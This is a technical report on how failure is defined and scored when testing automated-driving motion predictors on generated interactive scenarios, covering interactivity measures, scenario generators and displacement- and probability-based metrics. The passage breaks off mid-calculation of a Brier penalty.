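# Testing motion-prediction models for automated driving on generated interactive scenarios: how failure is defined and scored

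## What a motion predictor does and why recorded traffic is not enough to test it

A motion predictor is a learned model that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. Automated vehicles need such forecasts because braking and changing lanes take time, and a vehicle that reacts only once another driver has pulled out may react too late. Researchers train these models on recorded traffic and mostly test them on it too. Recordings contain few situations where a bad forecast could lead to a crash, so some researchers now test predictors on traffic that a program has generated or altered.

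Conventional driving software works in stages, usually in the order described in *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025). A perception module estimates where everything is and how it is moving. The predictor forecasts what other road users will do. The planner uses those forecasts to choose a path for the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle from whose point of view the forecasts are made, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) calls the forecasts the planner's primary inputs. Not every system has these parts. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in research towards single networks that go straight from sensor data to driving.

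### What goes in and what comes out

A predictor usually works from a cleaned-up description of the scene, not from camera images. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a typical source of such descriptions, a large public collection called the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It represents each road user as a box with a position, size, heading and velocity, recorded ten times a second. It also includes the state of the traffic lights and a map of lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps. The predictor receives one second of this history and must forecast the next eight.

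Other datasets use different lengths of history and forecast. The first Argoverse dataset used five-second clips, with two seconds of history and a three-second forecast. Its successor, Argoverse 2, provides five seconds of history for a six-second forecast. Across the well-known datasets, the forecast ranges from three to eight seconds.

A motion predictor outputs a small set of possible futures. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes the standard form as K paths, each a list of x and y positions at fixed future times, with one probability per path. K is very often six. The word "path" can be used loosely in this field. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the older literature, reserves it for a line on the ground without timing and uses "trajectory" for a line with timing. The paths that a motion predictor returns always have timing,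 so two of them can follow the same line and still differ if the car stops halfway in one and drives on in the other.

The predictor approximates a conditional distribution, p(x₁, …, x_N | C), where x₁ to x_N are the future positions of one road user at N time steps and C is everything in the scene up to now. Six paths with probabilities are a coarse summary of that distribution. Many models also predict a spread of likely positions around each point on a path, but most tests use the six central paths.

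Planners differ in how much of a predictor's output they use. Bouzidi and colleagues paired their predictors with two planners. One uses only the most probable path for each road user and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The other keeps several plans, each prepared for different predicted paths, and delays choosing between them.

### Learning from recordings

Nobody has to write down the right answers for the training data, because recorded traffic already contains them. The first second of a clip is the model's input, and the road users' movements over the next eight seconds are the correct answer. Wilson and colleagues call this self-labelling and give it as a reason the task suits machine learning so well.

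The same first second of motion can lead to different manoeuvres. If a model could predict only one path at a fork and were trained to minimise its average distance from the path actually driven, it would learn to aim between the two branches, where nobody drives. A common remedy, which Ettinger and colleagues used for their baseline models, is to have the model predict six paths and to correct only the one closest to the path driven. This leaves the other five free to cover other manoeuvres. The model learns a probability for each path at the same time.

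Context improves predictions considerably. Ettinger and colleagues started with a model that used only each vehicle's history, then added the map, the traffic lights and the relations between road users. Over eight seconds, the average distance between the recorded vehicle and the closest of six predicted paths fell from 2.63 m to 1.34 m. A rule that kept every vehicle at its current velocity was off by 11.0 m, though it predicted only one path instead of six.

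Models trained on recorded traffic learn what people usually do. Rudenko and colleagues assume, as they say is typical of the field, that road users behave in a goal-directed and non-erratic way, because otherwise the problem would be far harder or not even well posed. People who misjudge a gap or run a light don't fit this assumption, and they are also the people the planner most needs to be warned about.

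### Separate and joint prediction

Most predictors forecast each road user separately. Such a model may still take everyone's movements as input, so that a car's forecast depends on the pedestrian in front of it. But it outputs a separate set of six paths and probabilities for each road user, without indicating which of the car's paths goes with which of the pedestrian's.

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach a narrow gap from opposite ends, and each is as likely to go first as to wait. Separate forecasts would correctly give each car a 0.5 probability of going and a 0.5 probability of waiting. But multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.25 chance that both cars drive into the gap and a 0.25 chance that both wait, and real drivers do either far less often. A joint prediction forecasts the two cars together, so it would give "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" probabilities of about 0.5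 each.

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* task is a standard form of the joint problem. Given a map and one second of tracks, a model makes up to six joint forecasts for two interacting road users, each covering eight seconds and carrying a confidence value. The scoring uses only the order of the confidence values, so they need not add up to one and are not always strictly probabilities.

Ettinger and colleagues compared a simple model with and without joint training on pairs of interacting road users. At three seconds, the average error for vehicles was 0.65 m either way. At eight seconds, it was 3.81 m with joint training and 4.16 m without. The gain is modest, and they call the experiment preliminary, but it appears late in the forecast, as one would expect, after the two road users have had time to affect each other.

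### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The usual test is open-loop, meaning that nothing acts on the forecast. The tester gives the predictor the start of a recording and compares its forecast with what the road users did next, most simply by measuring the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. The big public competitions work this way and ask for a single forecast per scene, whereas a vehicle makes new forecasts repeatedly as it drives. Waymo is not holding formal competitions in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

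The top entries in these rankings now differ little in error. Bouzidi and colleagues found a gap of less than 15 cm between the first and hundredth entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and of only 8 cm across the first twenty on Waymo's. They wanted to know whether differences this small affect driving.

Closed-loop testing is meant to show how forecasts affect driving. At each time step, the predictor makes a forecast, the planner uses it to choose a path, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle a short distance along that path. The next step starts from the vehicle's new position, so the effects build up when a forecast makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

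*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes several ways the other road users in such a simulation can behave. They can replay their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does, follow a rule, or be controlled by a model trained on human driving. One such rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which speeds a car up along its lane unless it is near its desired speed or too close to the vehicle ahead. Because the traffic may be replayed, closed-loop testing does not guarantee that it responds to the ego vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues chose replay so that every predictor would face identical traffic.

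Bouzidi and colleagues found that better open-loop accuracy did not always bring better driving. In some cases, a version of a model with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the full one, or better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a finding by a team at Waymo that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power grow, but that this relation does not hold between families. The two results are in slight tension, because the smaller models Bouzidi and colleagues tested were cut-down copies of the same designs. A trend over many sizes can still hold despite a few exceptions, though, and neither result supports ranking two different designs by open-loop error alone.

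### Why recordings are a weak test

Wilson and colleagues write that "Much of driving is boring," and Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles usually go straight at constant speed. A predictor can do very well on such driving by assuming that each vehicle will continue straight at its current speed.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and challenging situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded some 70% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original, or roughly 2,000 miles. Dangerous interactions make up only part of this remainder, because the search also covered construction zones, debris on the road and special vehicles.

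Dataset builders try to get round the problem by searching large archives for interesting scenes, but this has limited benefit. Ettinger and colleagues looked for merges, lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic, and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. Puphal, Ramtekkar and Nishimiya (2025), in *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, ran a collision-risk model over the same dataset and compared its selections with those of two simpler filters. In each comparison, more than 90% of the road users were selected by neither filter. Interactions with pedestrians are especially scarce. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports only 411 interactions between a pedestrian and an automated vehicle in Argoverse 2. That was enough to train a model of pedestrian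 behaviour but too few for a large safety analysis, so the study generated 29,934 safety-critical sequences.

Whether safety-critical interactions are rare, however, depends on the threshold used, so a claim about rarity means little without one. *SinD 2.0* (2026) applies a time threshold of 3.0 seconds to several datasets and classes about 41% of the interactions in Waymo's data and about 49% in Argoverse 2 as safety-critical. These percentages are much higher than the figures above suggest because a three-second limit includes a lot of ordinary city traffic, and because they count interactions rather than miles or road users. Close encounters are common in these datasets, but few of them nearly injure anyone.

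More data would not solve every problem, because each recording shows only one outcome. Xu and colleagues object to distance-based scoring because it compares a path with the single future in the log, although several may have been reasonable. They asked experts to rate three alternative paths for the ego vehicle at a critical moment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Such ratings work for judging what the ego vehicle should do. They are less useful for judging a forecast of another road user, because an expert can say that a path is plausible but can hardly tell whether its probability was 0.05 or 0.2. Checking a probability requires many similar situations and a count of how they ended, and recordings contain too few dangerous situations for that.

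Recorded traffic also cannot respond when the ego vehicle drives differently. The drivers in a recording reacted to the ego vehicle as it drove that day. If the planner now brakes earlier, the recorded car behind follows its original path and drives into it. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 recorded scenes, gave the ego vehicle a different but physically feasible path, and replayed everyone else. At least one other road user collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers had picked the new paths to create conflict and checked them by hand, so the figure does not estimate how often replay goes wrong in general. It does rule out replay as a test of what happens when the ego vehicle does something new.

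Replayed traffic can make a predictor look worse than it is in two ways. Some collisions in the simulation would not have happened with attentive drivers, so it is unfair to blame the forecast for them. A predictor that correctly expects the car behind to slow down will also score badly, because the replayed car does not slow down. Simulated drivers who react remove these problems, but they may not react as people do.

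### An example: the left turn

This report uses one invented case to compare the different notions of failure. The ego vehicle is driving straight on towards a junction at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h). An oncoming car is waiting there and may turn left across the ego vehicle's path. The two paths cross 36 m ahead of the ego vehicle, a distance it will cover in 3 seconds at its present speed.

The predictor sends the planner six possible paths for the oncoming car. In five of them, which have a combined probability of 0.95, the car waits for the ego vehicle to pass. In the sixth, which has a probability of 0.05, the car turns immediately.

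The car turns.

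## What makes a scenario generated and interactive

In the left-turn example, the oncoming driver would normally wait for the approaching ego vehicle but would turn at once on an empty road. This dependence makes the scenario interactive: one road user would have moved differently if the other had. Researchers have to estimate whether this counterfactual is true, because a recording contains only what happened.

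A scenario is still interactive when the dependence runs in only one direction. A driver who turns without looking follows the same path whatever the ego vehicle does, but the ego vehicle has to brake, so its path depends on the turning car. This scenario is also hard to predict, because the driver does not wait for the approaching ego vehicle and one second of history showing a stationary car gives little warning.

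Traffic is interactive when road users affect each other's behaviour. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop together and sort out who goes first are interacting, though this happens every day and rarely hurts anyone. Traffic can also be crowded, rare or dangerous without being interactive. A car driving down a street with full pavements and parked cars on both sides might take the same path if the pavements were empty. A sofa in the lane of an empty motorway is rare, but the only road user there is the driver who steers round it. A driver who takes a wet bend too fast is in danger even with nobody else about. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) adds that closeness is not enough either, since two cars can pass near each other without either affecting the other.

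### Measuring interaction by arrival times

A simple measure is the difference between the times at which two road users reach their conflict point, the place where their paths cross. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle gets there in 3 seconds. If the oncoming car sets off now and needs 2.5 seconds, the difference is 0.5 seconds, and the car will probably still be in the way when the ego vehicle arrives. If the ego vehicle were twice as far away, it would need 6 seconds, so the difference would be 3.5 seconds and the oncoming driver could turn comfortably.

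*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure as one of several for finding risky scenes in Waymo's recordings. The measure needs only positions and speeds, but it can miss interactions that went well. If the oncoming driver lets the ego vehicle pass, waits for two more cars and then turns, the driver might reach the conflict point 8 seconds after the ego vehicle. A difference that large looks like no interaction.

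Stoler and colleagues try to correct for this by calculating where a road user would have gone if it had kept its speed along its lane, as a distracted driver might. They then score that hypothetical path against everyone else's recorded movements. This method detects a driver who slowed down to yield, but it misses the waiting car in the left-turn example, because a stationary car that keeps its speed stays where it is.

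### Surprise potential

Ding and colleagues estimate the counterfactual by running a predictor twice. They call the result surprise potential:

S(ξ) = D( F(ξ), F(G(ξ)) )

The predictor F first forecasts the unaltered scene ξ. The researchers then make a change G to one road user, run F again and measure the distance D between the two forecasts for the other road users. A large D means that the others' predicted movements depend on the altered road user.

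The most direct way to alter a scenario is to remove a road user. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) removes the ego vehicle and compares the forecasts for each neighbour with and without it. Ding and colleagues got their best results by replacing a vehicle's recent movements with other short pieces of driving from the dataset, such as a turn or a lane change. They kept only pieces that stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

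The distance D should account for probabilities as well as positions. The version that worked best was the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability that moves between paths by the square of the distance it moves, then add up the results. D is the smallest total that turns one forecast into the other. Suppose the predictor gives the oncoming car a 0.95 chance of waiting when the ego vehicle is there and a 0.15 chance when it is not. Turning the first forecast into the second moves 0.80 of probability from waiting to turning. If those two paths are 20 m apart and have the same spread, D is 0.80 × 20² = 320. For a parked car whose forecast stays the same, D is zero.

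To check surprise potential against people's judgement, Ding and colleagues asked five annotators to compare 1,000 pairs of scenes each from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and pick the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on these choices then ranked all the validation scenes. The best version of surprise potential had a rank correlation above 0.82 with this ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Baselines such as speed, time to collision, the number of road users within 5 m and the error of a learned predictor stayed below 0.3. A scene that a predictor gets wrong is therefore not necessarily one that people would call interactive. The 0.82 may somewhat overstate the agreement with people, because the model that stood in for the annotators was itself built on a motion predictor.

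An older version of the idea leaves the scenario unchanged. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) compares the ordinary forecast for road user B with the forecast from a model that is also given road user A's actual future. It scores the gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Ettinger and colleagues applied this to Waymo's dataset. In the part selected for interaction, the divergence was above 10 for 73% of pairs. The selection evidently worked, though 48% of pairs in the standard part were also above 10.

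Knowing A's future can change the forecast for B even if A has no effect on B. If cars A and B are waiting side by side at a red light, a model that knows A will set off in one second can infer that the light is about to change, and so that B will set off too. Changing A's past is closer to the counterfactual question, and Ding and colleagues found that it generally worked better than changing A's future.

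All these forecast-based measures use one predictor to choose tests for another, which is partly circular. Ding and colleagues report that most of the scenes their measure wrongly selected came from an unstable predictor. A person reviewing the selected scenes can catch those errors, but wrongly omitted scenes are harder to notice. If a predictor gives the oncoming car a 0.95 chance of waiting whether or not the ego vehicle is there, the surprise potential is zero and the left turn never enters the test set. The selection therefore leaves out interactions that the predictor fails to capture, which are the ones a tester most wants.

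The method in *Utilizing Hybrid Trajectory Prediction Models to Recognize Highly Interactive Traffic Scenarios* (Zipfl, Spickermann and Zöllner, 2023) has the same problem. Its predictor has one branch for an image of the road and another for the relations between road users, and the method uses the weight on the relations branch to measure interactivity. A predictor that had learned to ignore other traffic would therefore give every scene a low score. It helps to select scenes with a predictor that is designed differently from the one under test, but predictors trained on the same recordings may well have the same weaknesses.

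### Scripts, rules and added road users

A generated scenario is traffic that a program, simulator or learned model has produced, or recorded traffic that somebody has altered. The most direct way to make one is to write a description of it. An abstract scenario gives ranges of values. For example, the ego vehicle approaches at 8 to 14 m/s, and the oncoming driver turns if the gap is longer than a threshold between 2 and 5 seconds. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario. Scenic is a programming language for writing such descriptions. Testers can repeat a failure exactly, but the test covers only behaviour that somebody thought to describe.

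Rule-based simulators need less writing, because each car follows a general rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model. How interactive the traffic is depends on what the rule takes into account. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines this in nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving with its own simulator. nuPlan's rule-based cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, but they do not react to a vehicle in the next lane, even where the two lanes are about to merge. By the counterfactual test, such a car is not interacting with the ego vehicle until the ego vehicle enters its lane. nuPlan's pedestrians never respond to the ego vehicle, because they replay their recorded movements.

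Hallgarten and colleagues built the interPlan benchmark from 80 nuPlan scenes by adding road users and obstacles or changing the ego vehicle's destination. Some scenes contain a crashed car or a construction zone, and others require lane changes in light or heavy traffic. Some surrounding cars are programmed to drive assertively and react only once the ego vehicle is fully in their lane. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan.

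The added pedestrians meet the counterfactual test for interaction, but the trigger for their movement has little to do with how people respond to traffic. They step into the road when the ego vehicle comes near, so they would cross later if it arrived later. A real pedestrian who notices a car is more likely to hold back.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, used interPlan's tools to make a second set, InterPlan-LongTail. They combined ten base scenes with eight templates to get 80 fixed scenarios, each with at least one added pedestrian. The templates cover driving straight on, turning left or right, and meeting two pedestrians in succession. They left out traffic cones and stopped vehicles so that most scenarios would test yielding rather than getting around a blocked lane. Their two planners scored 34.89 and 40.70 overall.

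The 80 scenarios probably amount to fewer than 80 distinct tests. Three templates differ only in whether the surrounding drivers are assertive, cautious or mixed. One planner scored 33.30 on all three and the other scored between 41.19 and 42.08, so the pedestrian in these templates seems to have determined the scores almost alone.

### Steering a learned traffic model towards danger

Learned traffic models can produce more varied movements than a script, but they mostly produce ordinary traffic unless researchers steer them. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this by starting with the collision. It takes a recorded Waymo scene and chooses a moment at which a new car will hit the ego vehicle. It picks the new car's heading at random, places the car so that the two outlines overlap, and sets its speed by adding a random amount to the ego vehicle's.

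A learned model then works backwards from the crash to the start of the scene in half-second steps. At each step it chooses one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate and uses it to compute where the car must have been half a second earlier. Played forwards, the trajectory ends in a collision with the ego vehicle.

Some of these paths make no sense, so Liu and colleagues reject cars that mostly wait for the ego vehicle and cars that turn too sharply. Their curvature limit of 0.8 is loose. If the units are radians per metre, it allows a turning radius of 1.25 m, far tighter than an ordinary car can manage.

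In 500 Waymo scenes, the method produced a collision every time, while three earlier methods, including STRIVE, succeeded in 47% to 58% of attempts. For this comparison, it altered a car already in the scene instead of adding one. The method chooses the collision before it generates anything else, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Collisions with other traffic are more informative. The attacking car also hit other traffic in 39% of cases, against 26% to 36% for the earlier methods. The other traffic followed its recorded paths and could not get out of the way. A variant, Adv-BMT (Bi), lets the model move the other traffic as well, but this reduced the rate only to 37%.

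Guided diffusion works forwards. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into plausible paths by removing the noise in steps. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, nudge those steps with an energy function, a formula whose value is low when the wanted event happens. The aim is to draw paths from

p(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(−βE(x))

where q(x) is the probability of path x in ordinary traffic, E(x) is its energy and β sets the strength of the steering. With β at zero, the model produces ordinary traffic. As β grows, it accepts less and less likely paths in exchange for lower energy.

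For a car that cuts in, the energy is the average squared sideways distance between that car and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. Another formula penalises the car for getting further than a braking car would. Pal and colleagues caused conflicts at junctions by using the predicted time and distance of closest approach. Aiming the car at the ego vehicle's present position often led to abrupt or unavoidable crashes, so they aimed it at where the ego vehicle would be slightly later.

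Two planners scored 80.49 and 84.65 in normal traffic. On 25 hand-picked scenes in which a car both cut in and braked, their scores fell to 67.29 and 53.96 respectively, so the planner that was better in normal traffic became the worse one. Both planners were diffusion models closely related to the generator, and it is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder for them.

Nie and colleagues create attackers by taking the model the planner uses to predict surrounding traffic and training it to lower the planner's score. They use at most two attackers at a time.

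### Finding hard cases in recordings

Researchers can also look for dangerous scenarios in existing recordings instead of generating them. Stoler and colleagues scored roughly 170,000 Waymo scenes using speeds, braking, arrival times and similar features, including their what-if calculation. They held out the highest-scoring 20% as a test set and trained predictors on the rest.

One of these predictors, MTR, topped Waymo's leaderboard at the time. On the hard scenes, the average distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted one rose only from 0.72 m to 0.74 m, and the distance at the end stayed at 1.59 m. But the number of collisions between each predicted path and the other road users' recorded paths rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Part of that rise comes from the scenes, because overlaps between the recorded paths also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017. After subtracting these overlaps,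 MTR's collision figure is still more than twice as high on the hard scenes. A tester who looked only at distances would have missed this difference.

Mining works less well when it relies on simulator scores to identify difficult scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on a set of nuPlan scenes and examined the 51 where it scored below 60%. In 20 of these, the simulation was faulty, for instance because it started the ego vehicle off the road. In eight more, the simulated cars misbehaved, for example by running a red light, and another 13 showed only basic planner mistakes. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars, which happened partly because the pedestrians were replayed from recordings and the driving rule ignored neighbouring lanes.

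### Where the reference future comes from

A forecast is compared with a reference future, which is the path that a road user takes in the recording or simulation. The source of that path depends on the kind of scenario.

| Kind of scenario | Road user | Source of the reference future |
|---|---|---|
| Program with ranges | Scripted car | The script |
| Rule-based simulator | Surrounding car | A driving rule |
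| interPlan and InterPlan-LongTail | Added pedestrian | A script triggered by the ego vehicle |
| | Surrounding car | A driving rule |
| Adv-BMT | Attacking car | A learned model |
| | Other traffic | A human recording, or a learned model in the Bi variant |
| Guided diffusion (Pal and colleagues) | Attacking car | A steered learned model |
| | Surrounding car | A driving rule |
| | Pedestrian or cyclist | A human recording |
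| SafeShift | Everyone | A human recording |

When a predictor is tested on recorded human driving, an error shows that it failed to foresee what a person did, but when it is tested on cars controlled by rules, an error may only show that the rules don't match how people drive. At a merge, for example, a predictor might expect the car in the next lane to make room, as many drivers would. If that car follows a rule that ignores neighbouring lanes, it won't make room, and the sensible forecast counts as wrong.

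If a learned model supplies the reference future, the test measures how closely two models agree, and they may agree because they learned the same mistakes. Steering creates a different problem because it deliberately produces unlikely behaviour. If one oncoming driver in twenty turns in front of an approaching car, the forecast of 0.05 in the left-turn example is correct, but it will look badly wrong if the generator makes the oncoming driver turn every time.

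A human recording is not always a reliable reference. When Adv-BMT adds a car to a recorded scene, the other drivers replay their recorded paths and do not respond to it. In closed-loop tests, the reference future can also change with the planner, because the ego vehicle's driving affects how the other drivers behave. Two predictors may then face different futures from the same starting scene.

### Looking for collisions or for prediction errors

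Most of these generators search for scenarios that a planner handles badly. Liu and colleagues reward collisions and note that they tested their scenarios only on driving policies, the models that choose the ego vehicle's actions. Pal and colleagues report planner scores. Neither group reports how good the forecasts of the attacking car were.

A collision can happen even with a perfect forecast. In the left-turn example, the predictor could give the turn a probability of 0.9 and the planner could still brake too late. Pal and colleagues found a similar problem. When a car cut in or braked, their planners relied on slowing down and never tried to steer around it. A better predictor might have given them earlier warning, but it would not have made them swerve. A forecast can also be completely wrong without causing a collision. If the ego vehicle is about to turn off before the junction, a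 wrong forecast of the oncoming car doesn't affect how the ego vehicle drives, so a search for collisions will miss the error.

A generator can search for prediction errors only if its objective includes the forecast. Some researchers make small changes to a road user's history or to the map until the forecast goes wrong. However, the largest error this search finds may concern a car that the ego vehicle has already passed, so it may not matter for the ego vehicle's driving.

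## Failure as distance from what happened

In the left-turn example, the oncoming car turned, and the predictor had given that outcome a probability of 0.05. The usual scores measure the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions and do not take the probability into account.

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all time steps of the forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step.

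ADE = (1/N) · Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖

FDE = ‖x̂_N − x_N‖

Here x̂ₜ is the predicted position at step t, xₜ is the position in the reference future, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between them. A three-step prediction that is off by 1, 2 and 6 m has an ADE of 3 m and an FDE of 6 m.

A predictor that returns K paths has K such errors, and the benchmarks keep only the smallest:

minADE = min over k of ADE(k)

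minFDE = min over k of FDE(k)

The Argoverse and Waymo benchmarks calculate minADE differently. *Argoverse* (2019), the paper that introduced the first Argoverse dataset, selects the path with the smallest final error and reports that path's average error. For Waymo, Ettinger and colleagues report the smallest average error of any path. If one path has an average error of 1.0 m and ends 3 m off, and another has an average error of 1.5 m and ends 2 m off, the minADE is 1.5 m by Argoverse's rule and 1.0 m by Waymo's.

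Suppose that in a 5-second forecast of the left turn, the "turns" path ends 0.5 m from the car's true position and the five "waits" paths end about 20 m from it. The minFDE is 0.5 m, which is an excellent score. If only the most probable path counted, the error would be about 20 m.

### From an error to a failure

An error in metres counts as a failure only when it exceeds a set limit, which is 2.0 m in Argoverse. If none of the K paths ends within 2.0 m of the reference endpoint, the case is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of cases that are misses. (One sentence in the Argoverse paper gives the limit as 1.0 m, but the definition and the results use 2.0 m.) Wilson and colleagues kept the 2.0 m limit for Argoverse 2 but doubled the forecast from three seconds to six, which made the test harder because errors grow with time.

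Ettinger and colleagues argue that a single distance cannot suit both a crawling car and a fast one, or both a near moment and a distant one. They also wanted to treat a wrong lane differently from a wrong speed. Waymo's limits therefore form a rectangle, with twice as much room along the direction of travel as across it. The rectangle grows with the forecast time, and it shrinks for slow road users by a factor that depends on the speed v at the start of the forecast:

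γ(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4), kept between 0.5 and 1, with v in m/s

| Benchmark | Time of scoring | Limit for a car starting from rest | Limit for a car at 11 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 3 s | 2 m in any direction | 2 m in any direction |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 2 m in any direction | 2 m in any direction |
| Waymo | 3 s | 0.5 m across, 1 m along | 1 m across, 2 m along |
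| Waymo | 5 s | 0.9 m across, 1.8 m along | 1.8 m across, 3.6 m along |
| Waymo | 8 s | 1.5 m across, 3 m along | 3 m across, 6 m along |

The same forecast can pass one test and fail another. If a fast car ends up 1.5 m to the side of its predicted position after three seconds, the forecast is a hit under Argoverse's rule and a miss under Waymo's. If the car is 5 m further along its lane than predicted after eight seconds, the forecast is a hit under Waymo's rule but would be a miss under a fixed limit of 2 m. Anyone who searches generated scenarios for failures also needs such a limit, and the number of failures found depends partly on which limit they choose.

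The rectangle's orientation also matters for a turning car. Ettinger and colleagues align it with the car's heading at the start of the forecast, but *The WayHome* (2023), which presents a predictor for long forecasts, describes Waymo's rule as using the heading at the moment of scoring. The oncoming car in the left turn starts from rest and rotates by about 90 degrees. A forecast that puts it 1.5 m too far along its new direction after five seconds would be a hit if the rectangle follows the heading at scoring, because the lengthwise limit is 1.8 m, but a miss if it follows the starting heading, because the error would count as sideways, where the limit is 0.9 m.

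The left-turn forecast, with its error of 0.5 m, passes all these tests. No benchmark in the table would record a miss.

A miss rate also counts an error of 2.1 m the same as one of 100 m. This keeps a few very large errors from dominating the result but hides how large they are. A test at a single moment doesn't measure how the car got there. A forecast in which the car slows for a second and then speeds up can end in the right place but be wrong about when the car crosses the ego vehicle's lane. *ModeSeq* (2024) uses a stricter rule in its experiments on Waymo's data, under which a path matches only if it stays within both limits at every time step.

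### Two errors of the same size

Suppose the oncoming car pulls out more slowly. After 3 seconds, when the ego vehicle would reach the junction, the car's front bumper is 1 m inside the ego vehicle's lane. One predictor puts the car 2 m too far back, with its bumper 1 m short of the lane. Another puts it 2 m too far forward, with its bumper 3 m inside the lane.

Both errors are exactly 2 m. Argoverse would count neither as a miss, because neither exceeds its limit, and Waymo would count both. Yet the one fact the planner needs is whether the lane is blocked, and only the second forecast correctly shows that it is.

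Displacement error does not depend on the direction of the error or on where the lanes are. Waymo's rectangle separates errors along the path from errors across it, but it is also symmetrical, so a prediction too far forward is scored the same as one equally far back. A smaller limit would not help, since a car can be 20 cm inside a lane or 20 cm outside it. How much such an error matters depends on what the ego vehicle does next, and judging predictions by that is a separate definition of failure.

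### Why only the closest path counts

The argument for keeping the smallest of K errors is that a recording shows only one of several possible futures. If a driver at a fork goes left, a model should not be penalized for also forecasting the right-hand branch. *Argoverse* makes this argument and adds that it may be unfair to score several forecasts against a single outcome at all. Unlikely paths are also useful to a planner, which cannot prepare for a turn that is missing from the forecast.

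But the minimum doesn't account for the other paths. The same paper acknowledges that a model with five good paths gets the same error as a model with one good path and four bad ones. *PBP* (2023) points out that the bad paths can even leave the road or run against the lane direction without penalty.

A predictor can exploit this by spreading out its guesses. For example, it can place six endpoints along the line the oncoming car would follow if it turned, at 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 m from the car. Every point on the first 24 m of that line is then within 2 m of an endpoint. The miss rate along this line is zero whether the car waits, creeps forward or turns briskly, even if the predictor contains no information about how drivers behave.

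Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as a model made more predictions, an improvement they call artificial. In the Argoverse 2 rankings of December 2022, the six listed entries missed in 59% to 64% of cases when scored on one path, and in 17% to 22% when scored on six. Some of the drop in miss rate reflects real uncertainty about what drivers will do and some comes from having more attempts, but the miss rate does not show how much comes from each.

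One remedy is to check all the paths against the map. *Argoverse* proposes drivable area compliance, the share of predicted paths that never leave the road. In its single-path results, a neural network using only the vehicle's own history had a final error of 4.97 m and a compliance of 0.93. A method that looked up similar past trajectories and used the map to discard those that left the road had a larger final error, 7.62 m, but a higher compliance, 0.99. *Diverse Multiple Trajectory Prediction Using a Two-stage Prediction Network* (2022) adds a score for whether the paths cover the manoeuvres that the lanes allow. These checks would catch a car predicted to drive over the pavement, but not the left-turn forecast, because all six of its paths are legal and physically possible.

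### Bringing in the probabilities

The error in the left turn, if there was one, lay in the probabilities. Argoverse's Brier-minFDE takes these into account by adding a penalty to the final error:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the closest path. For the left turn this gives 0.5 + 0.95² ≈ 1.40. A predictor with the same path and a probability of 0.95 on the turn would score about 0.50.

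The penalty can change which model ranks first. In the Argoverse 2 rankings of December 2022, BANet came first with a Brier-minFDE of 1.92. One version of GANet had a slightly smaller minFDE (1.34 m against 1.36 m) and a lower miss rate (17% against 19%), but its Brier-minFDE was 1.96 because it gave the closest path less probability on average.

The formula adds a squared probability to a distance, and their relative weighting is arbitrary. The penalty can never exceed 1, so being completely wrong about the turn adds no more to the score than one extra metre of error. A predictor that gave the turn a probability of 0.95 but placed the car 1.5 m off would score about 1.50 and rank below the predictor that expected the car to wait.

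A less obvious defect appears when an outcome really is rare. Suppose the 0.05 was correct, because one driver in twenty turns at this kind of junction, and suppose each of the five "waits" paths is the closest equally often, in 19% of cases. A predictor that reports these true probabilities incurs an average penalty of

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.81² ≈ 0.668.

A predictor that gives the turn no probability at all, and each "waits" path 0.20, incurs

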